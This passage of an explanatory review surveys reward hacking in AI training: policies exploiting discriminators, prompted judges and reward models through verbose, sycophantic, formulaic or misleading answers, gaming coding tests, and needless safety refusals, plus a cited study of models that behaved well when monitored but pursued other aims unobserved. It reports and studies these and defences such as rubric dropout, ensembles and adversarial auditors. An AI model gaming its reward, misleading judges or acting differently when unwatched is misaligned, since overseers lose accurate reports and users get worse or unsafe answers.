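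In robotics too, a discriminator's accuracy is a poor guide to its value as a reward. In *TAD*, Zhu and Wang (2026) applied the same kind of distillation to a simulated robot arm controlled by a model that takes camera images and instructions as input. An early discriminator distinguished the teacher from the student with 99.8 per cent accuracy, yet the student's success rate stayed at about 25 per cent. The best later version reached 76.6 per cent after changes to the discriminator's inputs, the form of the reward and the student's learning rate, among other things. That version's discriminator received only the positions of the arm's joints, so it couldn't detect whether the gripper was holding anything.

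### Combining a discriminator with another reward

If developers can check the final answer, they can use the discriminator as a supplement. Liu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Adversarial Reasoner*, cut a model's reasoning into slices of at most about 320 tokens and have a smaller model approve or reject each one. The policy's reward is

R = (1 if the final answer is correct, otherwise 0) + (share of slices approved).

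A wrong answer thus earns 1 if the discriminator approves every slice of its reasoning, the same as a correct answer with every slice rejected. But when two attempts have the same share of approved slices, the correct one always earns more, so a model that fools the discriminator still gains by answering correctly.

The discriminator first trains on examples labelled by an OpenAI model, then trains alongside the policy. It learns to distinguish the policy's slices from reference slices and to produce outputs that agree with whether the final answer was correct. The first objective trains it to label even the policy's sound reasoning "not expert", as VICE does with a robot's successes, and the second partly corrects this.

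Liu and colleagues started from a 7B reasoning model that scored 54.0 per cent on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition. Training with the answer check alone raised the score to 56.3. Adding a frozen discriminator gave 58.6, and co-training the discriminator instead gave 61.3. The frozen discriminator did not cause a collapse like GAD's, probably because the answer check still counted for half of the maximum reward, though the run also lasted only 400 steps. Co-training beat freezing by 2.7 points, which is less than one problem in a competition of 30, but the scores are averages over three training runs with ten attempts each.

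Liu and colleagues also tried removing the answer check and rewarding only the first three slices of reasoning. The model reached 57.7 per cent after 6 hours of training, compared with 56.3 per cent after 16 hours with the answer check alone. They warn that training the two models together risks reward hacking, since the discriminator may become too lenient and the reasoning plausible but shallow. They did not measure how often the discriminator approved unsound slices as training went on.

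In music, a discriminator can limit the hacking of a different reward. Wu, Brade and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Adversarial Post-Training Mitigates Reward Hacking in Live Human-AI Music Interaction*, trained a model to play chords under a live melody without knowing the next notes. Their main reward came from learned models of how well chords fit a melody. The policy learned to repeat a few simple chords that fit almost any melody. A penalty for moving away from a reference model, the usual defence, did not prevent this.

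They then added a second reward, −log(1 − D), where D is a discriminator's estimate of the probability that a chord sequence comes from real music. The discriminator receives only the chords. Endless repetition scores poorly on this reward because it is easy to recognise as artificial. Varied chords that ignore the melody still score poorly on the first reward.

Wu and colleagues keep this discriminator frozen much of the time. After a warm-up, they update it only when its reward, averaged over the last three policy updates, exceeds 1. That corresponds to a D of about 0.63, at which the discriminator classifies the policy's chords as more likely real than not. The reward function therefore stays fixed until the policy scores well, whether through better music or by exploiting an error in the discriminator. The rule seems a sensible compromise between a reward that never changes and one that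 changes too fast for the policy to follow. But if only a few sequences use an exploit, the average may stay below 1 and the discriminator won't be updated to correct it.

Wu and colleagues tested the model on recorded melodies, with a second model that improvised melodies, and in live sessions with 12 expert musicians. They report more varied chords, better harmony and faster adaptation than with reinforcement learning alone, and the musicians felt more in control.

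### Harmful answers

These studies measured length, correctness, variety, ratings from other models or people, and how closely the student matched the style it was trained to imitate. None measured harmful output. The reward hacking they reported led to long-winded answers, weak reasoning or dull chords, which are poor but not unsafe.

The medical questions in the R-AIRL experiments come closest to a safety test. An 8B Llama model answered 79.5 per cent of them correctly after imitation and 77.6 per cent after the best version of R-AIRL, but the difference is within the margin of error. The two Qwen models did slightly better with R-AIRL. However, these were exam questions, and a fatal mistake lowers the score no more than a harmless one.

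Good ratings wouldn't rule out harm either, because a discriminator's score depends on the teacher. If the teacher sometimes recommends a dangerous dose and the student never has, the discriminator gives that recommendation a high score. Neither fresh negatives nor a longer memory would lower the score until the student had learned to give the same advice.

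## Language models and reward models as judges

A discriminator's score depends on who tends to write similar text. Developers usually want a score for how good an answer is, and they get it from a language model or a reward model instead.

A **prompted judge** is an existing language model instructed to grade answers, often against a list of criteria called a rubric. A **reward model** is a language model with a new final layer that outputs one number, and it learns from people's choices between pairs of answers. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) gives the standard loss. It is the same as the loss for GAD's discriminator, with the preferred answer in place of the teacher's and the rejected answer in place of the student's. Developers normally collect people's choices before the policy starts training.

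Training a policy on such a reward model is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Language models and reward models used as judges usually stay frozen while the policy trains, like the frozen discriminator that led GAD's student to write longer and longer answers. They therefore show what happens when the judge isn't trained against the policy.

### Scores that rise while quality falls

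As a policy moves away from the text a judge can grade reliably, the judge's score often keeps rising while the true quality stalls or falls. This is called over-optimization. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the first careful measurements of it in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human ratings were too expensive, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on these labels. They then optimized a policy against a proxy and graded the results with the gold model.

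They measured how far the policy had moved by its KL divergence from the starting policy. To compute it, take the new policy's answers, divide each one's probability under the new policy by its probability under the old one, and average the logarithms of these ratios. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, the gold score followed

- d(α − βd) when they picked the proxy's favourite among n answers;
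- d(α − β log d) when they used reinforcement learning.

The constants α and β depend on the proxy and on the method. If, for example, α = 1 and β = 0.25 in the first formula, the gold score peaks at d = 2, which corresponds to picking the best of about 147 answers. It returns to its starting value at d = 4, which corresponds to picking the best of about 24 million. Gao and colleagues fitted this formula to results for up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

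Larger proxy reward models and more labels gave higher gold scores, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons hardly did better than chance. A larger policy did not over-optimize more. A penalty on KL divergence only stopped the policy earlier on the same curve, as ending training sooner would have done.

Random noise in the proxy can't explain the fall in quality. If the proxy's score is the true quality plus independent, normally distributed noise of equal variance, each extra point of proxy score still brings half a point of quality on average, so quality rises more slowly than the score but doesn't fall. A constant error does even less harm, as *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out, because it leaves the order of the answers unchanged. Quality falls only if the errors favour the kind of answer that optimization is already producing more of.

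### The same pattern with current judges

In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) found over-optimization with a prompted judge. They trained Qwen3 models on medical and scientific questions, with GPT-4o-mini grading each answer against a rubric. Every 20 steps, both this judge and a stronger one, Claude Sonnet 4.6, graded answers to questions from a different collection. On the medical questions, the 8B model's score from the stronger judge peaked at 31.2 per cent around step 240 and then declined, while its score from the training judge kept rising, to 72 per cent. On the scientific questions, the score from the stronger judge fell more than 21 points from its peak.

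The training judge's errors were almost all in the policy's favour. It accepted many criteria that the stronger judge rejected, but it wrongly rejected at most 3.1 per cent. Late in training, the policy's answers were mostly repeated headings and placeholder lists.

As a remedy, Yang and colleagues leave out a random part of the rubric at every step, so that no single trick always raises the score. They grade all answers to the same question on the same remaining criteria, which keeps the scores comparable. The table gives the stronger judge's scores for the 8B model. "Late" is the average over steps 400 to 600.

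| Criteria left out | Medical, peak | Medical, late | Science, peak | Science, late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2 | 28.2 | 67.5 | 50.4 |
| About 30% | 30.9 | 29.2 | 69.4 | 56.8 |
| About 50% | 31.5 | 30.1 | 69.8 | 57.4 |

Scores still fell after the peak, but by less. Part of the problem is that some criteria in a rubric overlap. If three criteria test the same thing, dropping each independently with probability one half removes all three only one time in eight. Dropping similar criteria together worked better.

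A stronger judge can also be wrong. Yang and colleagues note that a fixed bias in the stronger judge could not make its score fall while the other score rises, but they can't exclude errors that change as the policy changes. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) show in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* that such errors occur. They used gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, as the gold judge and trained smaller Qwen3 judges to reproduce its scores from 0 to 9. Some of the trained judges gave the score directly, and others reasoned in writing first. On stored answers, the two kinds matched the gold judge nearly equally well.

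When the judges were used as rewards, policies trained on the direct judges scored higher and higher with those judges but eventually lower with the gold judge. Policies trained on the reasoning judges scored very highly with the gold judge too, but they did so by giving unhelpful answers that misled it. The effect extended to GPT-4.1, which had played no part in training. With GPT-4.1 as the judge, one 8B Llama policy beat Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash in about 90 per cent of creative-writing comparisons. Adding a KL penalty did not improve the results.

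A gold score that stays high is therefore weaker evidence than one that falls. Written reasoning also doesn't reliably make a judge's reward better. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes another set of judges that benefited from reasoning, but the benefit shrank, and often reversed, once a policy trained on them. RARO's critic also reasons before judging, but it keeps learning from the policy's answers. Judges can even give high scores to meaningless text.

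### When a penalty on drift fails

RLHF usually maximizes the average reward minus β times the KL divergence from the starting policy. The KL term is a penalty meant to keep the policy where the judge is reliable. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove that this penalty can fail completely if the judge's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of large errors falls more slowly than exponentially with their size. The title refers to Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

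Suppose the starting policy has a very small probability q of writing a worthless answer that the judge scores at t or more. A new policy writes such answers with probability α and otherwise behaves as before. If q is far smaller than α, the KL divergence is about α log(α/q). In every row of the table, α is 10/t, so the average reward rises by at least 10. The probability q is 1/t³ with the heavy tail and e^(−t) with the light tail.

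| Score t | Share of answers α | KL divergence, heavy tail | KL divergence, light tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 | 9.9 |
| 100,000 | 0.01% | 0.0024 | 10.0 |
| 10,000,000 | 0.0001% | 0.00003 | 10.0 |

With the light tail, gaining the extra reward always requires a KL divergence of about 10, so a large enough β makes the penalty exceed the gain. With the heavy tail, the required divergence shrinks towards zero, so no value of β is large enough. The policy in the last row gives one worthless answer in a million and is otherwise unchanged. The failure is "catastrophic" in the sense that the policy's reward has risen by at least 10 while its answers are no better than before training. Whether it harms anyone depends on what the rare answers contain.

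Kwa and colleagues then examined two open reward models. They tested only one on text from a chat model, and its scores looked light-tailed. On random text, one model's scores looked light-tailed and the other's were ambiguous. They also ran a separate search for high-scoring text, but using the best result in 1 per cent of answers would have raised the average reward by only about 0.02, at a KL divergence of 13.35.

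A bounded reward rules the problem out, and two features of the methods in earlier sections also limit it. GRPO divides by the spread of scores within a group, so in a group of eight, an answer's advantage is at most about 2.6, however high its score. An ideal discriminator's logit also can't have a heavy tail. If some answers are at least e^t times as likely under the expert as under the policy, the policy must produce them with a total probability of at most e^(−t), or the expert's probabilities would add up to more than 1. This bound isn't guaranteed for a real discriminator where it lacks data.

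Light tails are not enough for safety. Kwa and colleagues prove that with light tails, quality keeps rising as the penalty weakens, but only if the errors are independent of quality and quality has no upper limit. They also describe a judge that misleads even though its errors average zero at every level of quality. In their example, quality follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The judge adds a random error with a standard deviation of 2 when quality is between −1 and 1, and scores all other answers exactly. The table shows the result of keeping only answers above a given score.

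| Lowest score accepted | Share of answers kept | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|
| No limit | 100% | 0 |
| 0 | 50% | 0.56 |
| 1 | 37% | 0.74 |
| 2 | 14% | 0.57 |
| 3 | 5% | 0.34 |
| 4 | 2% | 0.32 |

As selection gets stricter, quality rises and then falls, because strict selection mostly finds ordinary answers that the judge overrates by chance. Under far stricter selection, quality climbs back towards 1 but goes no higher. Kwa and colleagues give the limit as 0, but the better ordinary answers need slightly smaller errors in their favor to score as high, so selection eventually favors them. Nothing in this example lies outside the judge's data, so over-optimization alone doesn't prove that a policy has entered a region the data doesn't cover.

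### Ensembles and uncertainty penalties

One common defence is to train several reward models and distrust answers on which they disagree. The variance of their scores is the usual measure of uncertainty, according to *RewardUQ* (2026). Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, show that the usual ways of combining the scores are special cases or approximations of one formula:

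r̃ = −β log(average of e^(−r/β)),

where β is the weight of the KL penalty. Suppose that three models give answer A the scores 5, 5 and 5, and answer B the scores 9, 8 and 1.

| Combined score | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average (β very large) | 5 | 6.0 |
| Formula with β = 10 | 5 | 5.3 |
| Formula with β = 1 | 5 | 2.1 |
| Lowest score (β close to 0) | 5 | 1 |

For large β, the formula is approximately the average minus the usual uncertainty penalty, which is the variance divided by 2β. A smaller β makes the reward more conservative, which makes sense because a weaker KL penalty lets the policy move further from its starting point.

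Only one of these sources directly compares an ensemble with a single reward model, and its ensemble uses the plain average. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) measured sycophancy as how often a Llama 3.1 8B model gave up a correct answer when the user disagreed. The rate was 34.1 per cent before reinforcement learning, 67.6 per cent after training on one reward model and 49.8 per cent after training on an ensemble. The ensemble thus prevented just over half of the increase, but it also reduced the model's helpfulness score from 79.2 to 66.9.

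Ensembles can't detect errors that all their members share, as happened with the dynamics models on the slippery floor. *Rent-Seeking Language Models* (2026) notes that reward models which start from the same pretrained network make correlated errors. In designs that need fewer resources, the members share even more. Some use one network with several final layers, and others give each member its own small set of added weights. *UMM-RM* (2025) cites a comparison in which the added weights worked better against reward hacking.

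Uncertainty can also be estimated from a single model. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) lowers the reward when an answer's internal features look unusual compared with those of answers the model gave before reinforcement learning. This would catch an error that a whole ensemble shares, if the answer's features are unusual. But like every penalty on unfamiliarity, it also penalizes good answers of a new kind. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) combines the model's uncertainty with disagreement among the people who labelled its data. It reports 93.6 per cent fewer cases of reward hacking, but only in grid worlds, where there are far fewer ways to go wrong than in text.

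### Reward models trained on altered text

Developers can also give the reward model examples from regions that ordinary preference data don't cover. In *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026) trained reward models on deliberately altered texts alongside the usual preference pairs, and penalized the models whenever an alteration raised the score. The deliberate errors in R-AIRL's training data work similarly.

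They then trained Llama 3.1 8B policies on ordinary and on adversarially trained reward models, with two strengths of KL penalty. Google's Gemini 3 Flash compared the policies' answers on 1,774 prompts.

| KL penalty | Preferred adversarially trained | Tie | Preferred ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 46.3% | 11.1% | 42.6% |
| 0.02 | 46.1% | 14.0% | 39.9% |

The differences are statistically significant but small. The policies also drifted less from their starting point, which is consistent with the new reward models having fewer errors to exploit. A reward that teaches less would also reduce drift, but the preferences make that explanation less likely.

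A version with stronger adversarial training had a higher loss on held-out preference pairs than the ordinary reward model, but it produced policies about as good as those in the table. Accuracy on stored answers again predicted poorly how useful a reward was in training. Like Liu and colleagues' experiment, this evaluation uses a language model as the final judge, and that model could also be misled.

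### An auditor that gates the reward

Adversarial Reward Auditing (ARA), the method of Beigi and colleagues, brings back an adversarial loop without retraining the reward model:

1. Freeze the reward model R. Train a language model, the Hacker, to score highly on R while avoiding detection.
2. Train a small classifier, the Auditor, to tell answers that people preferred from the Hacker's answers. It reads the reward model's internal activations and outputs A, the estimated probability that an answer is genuine.
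3. Freeze the Auditor and train the actual policy on the reward R × A^γ, where γ sets how severe the gate is.

Step 2 has the same labelling problem as VICE, because some of the Hacker's answers are good. Beigi and colleagues therefore favour negatives that score above the answer people preferred and that differ, inside the reward model, from what usually separates preferred answers from rejected ones. They also keep training the Auditor on old Hacker answers it failed to detect, so that it doesn't forget earlier tricks.

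The test compared 500 genuine answers with 500 exploits that had similarly high rewards, averaging 0.91 and 0.89 respectively. The Auditor gave the genuine answers an average probability of 0.89 of being genuine, and the exploits 0.21. With γ = 2, the gate multiplies each reward by the square of this probability, so a genuine answer with these average values keeps a reward of about 0.72 and an exploit keeps 0.04. The gate works only with positive rewards, because multiplying a negative reward by a small number would raise it.

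The table gives results for Llama 3.1 8B. Test gaming is the share of coding answers that exploit the visible tests instead of solving the problem.

| Training | Sycophancy | Answer length (tokens) | Test gaming | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 34.1% | 142 | 3.8% | 44.8 |
| Reward model alone | 67.6% | 341 | 56.9% | 79.2 |
| With a KL penalty | 53.8% | 261 | 43.7% | 70.1 |
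| Ensemble average | 49.8% | 219 | 40.6% | 66.9 |
| Reward model retrained on the Hacker's answers | 43.1% | 184 | 32.3% | 70.4 |
| ARA | 36.4% | 157 | 18.4% | 78.6 |

ARA removed nearly all of the added sycophancy with almost no loss of helpfulness. It did less well on coding, where gaming was still almost five times as common as before reinforcement learning. Retraining the reward model on the same Hacker data helped less than ARA did, so some of the improvement came from the gate itself.

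The Auditor also works poorly on some kinds of exploit missing from its training data. Beigi and colleagues trained it on one kind of exploit and tested how well it told another kind from genuine answers, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. It transferred well between sycophancy and length, scoring 0.75 to 0.77, but scored only 0.55 to 0.62 between either of these and test gaming. An Auditor trained on sycophancy reduced test gaming from 61.3 to 48.2 per cent, while one trained on coding reduced it to 19.6 per cent.

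In step 3 the Auditor is a frozen classifier, so it can't be corrected if the policy finds an exploit that the Hacker missed. Beigi and colleagues argue that training the Auditor against an opponent trying to evade it makes it robust to the milder pressure of ordinary training. Their results support this for the exploits they measured. AMP's discriminator had similar training and still failed once frozen, but it supplied the whole style reward. The Auditor only scales down another reward.

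### Updating the reward model alongside the policy

Cooper, a method from Hong, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Cooper*, retrains the reward model at every step. It applies to mathematics problems with a known answer, which the reward model receives together with the question and the policy's solution. Each update uses one pair of solutions per problem:

- **The positive** is one of the policy's own solutions that a rule-based checker has accepted. In a preliminary test, 96 per cent of the solutions this checker accepted were correct, but it recognized only 63 per cent of the correct ones.
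- **The negative** is the same solution after another language model has rewritten it to reach a wrong answer.

Hong and colleagues compared Cooper with the checker alone and with the same reward model frozen. For Llama 3.2 1B, average accuracy on five sets of problems was:

| Reward | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 38.5% |
| Frozen reward model | 24.8% |
| Checker alone | 42.2% |
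| Cooper | 42.7% |

Training against the frozen reward model made the policy much worse than before. In a run with a Qwen model, accuracy collapsed around step 120, just as the reward jumped to nearly 1. With Cooper, the reward stayed around 0.5.

The reward model's accuracy on a benchmark of stored solutions stayed near 89.7 per cent throughout Cooper's training. The updates must therefore have mattered mainly for solutions unlike those in the benchmark. It is less clear why they worked. Unlike GAIL and GAD, Cooper makes its negatives by rewriting correct solutions, so a trick that yields wrong answers never enters the training data directly. The constant changes to the reward model may have stopped the policy from relying on any one error, but the experiments did not test this.

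Cooper outperforms the checker alone by only half a percentage point, and it can't work without a checker. For tasks that have none, the closest equivalent is to collect new human preferences and retrain. According to *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, this slows over-optimization, but each round brings less improvement than the last. *Rent-Seeking Language Models* tests a less demanding compromise, in which a gold judge checks some of the answers during training, and reports that frequent checks curb the unearned reward.

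### Do judges favour harmful answers?

Most of the reward hacking described so far produced long, flattering, formulaic or unhelpful answers. None of the experiments above set out to test whether judges also give high scores to harmful content when it is unfamiliar. Tamber and colleagues, for example, define a failure as a worse text outscoring a better one, regardless of content. They do warn that errors in a reward model could lead it to give unsafe answers high scores.

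The closest evidence of harm comes from the medical questions in Yang and colleagues' study. Over-optimization did the most damage on criteria about substance, such as accuracy, completeness and attention to the patient's context. At the end of training, the 8B model met 31.3 per cent of the criteria on context, compared with 44.0 per cent when half of the rubric was left out at each step. Its communication scores were almost the same, at 35.4 and 35.9 per cent. A well-presented answer that overlooks a patient's circumstances could injure someone. But the 4B model's context scores barely differed, and an unmet criterion may be a harmless omission. The judge had also credited content that wasn't there, which is different from preferring dangerous advice.

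Sycophancy and test gaming can also do damage, if a user acts on a false belief or a company installs code that only appears to work. Beigi and colleagues found that learning one such habit can increase another. When they trained a Hacker only on test gaming, its sycophancy rose from 36.2 to 58.7 per cent, although nothing rewarded it for agreeing with users. They also cite a 2025 study by MacDiarmid and colleagues, in which models that had learned to exploit a reward later behaved well when monitored but pursued other aims when unobserved. Harm would then come from what the policy learns by cheating, even if the judge never gave a harmful answer a high score.

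Other evidence points towards too much caution. *IR³* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) lists needless safety refusals among the well-documented forms of reward hacking. The answers that misled Liu and colleagues' gold judge were also unhelpful rather than dangerous. That judge had instructions to value harmlessness, which may have steered the policy towards errors that look safe. A judge without such instructions, or one whose training data contain few dangerous answers, might err towards too little caution.

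A direct test would compare the judge's scores for harmful and harmless answers that are equally unfamiliar to it and equally well written. The next step would be to train a policy on the judge's scores and have people, rather than another language model, count the policy's harmful answers at several points in training.
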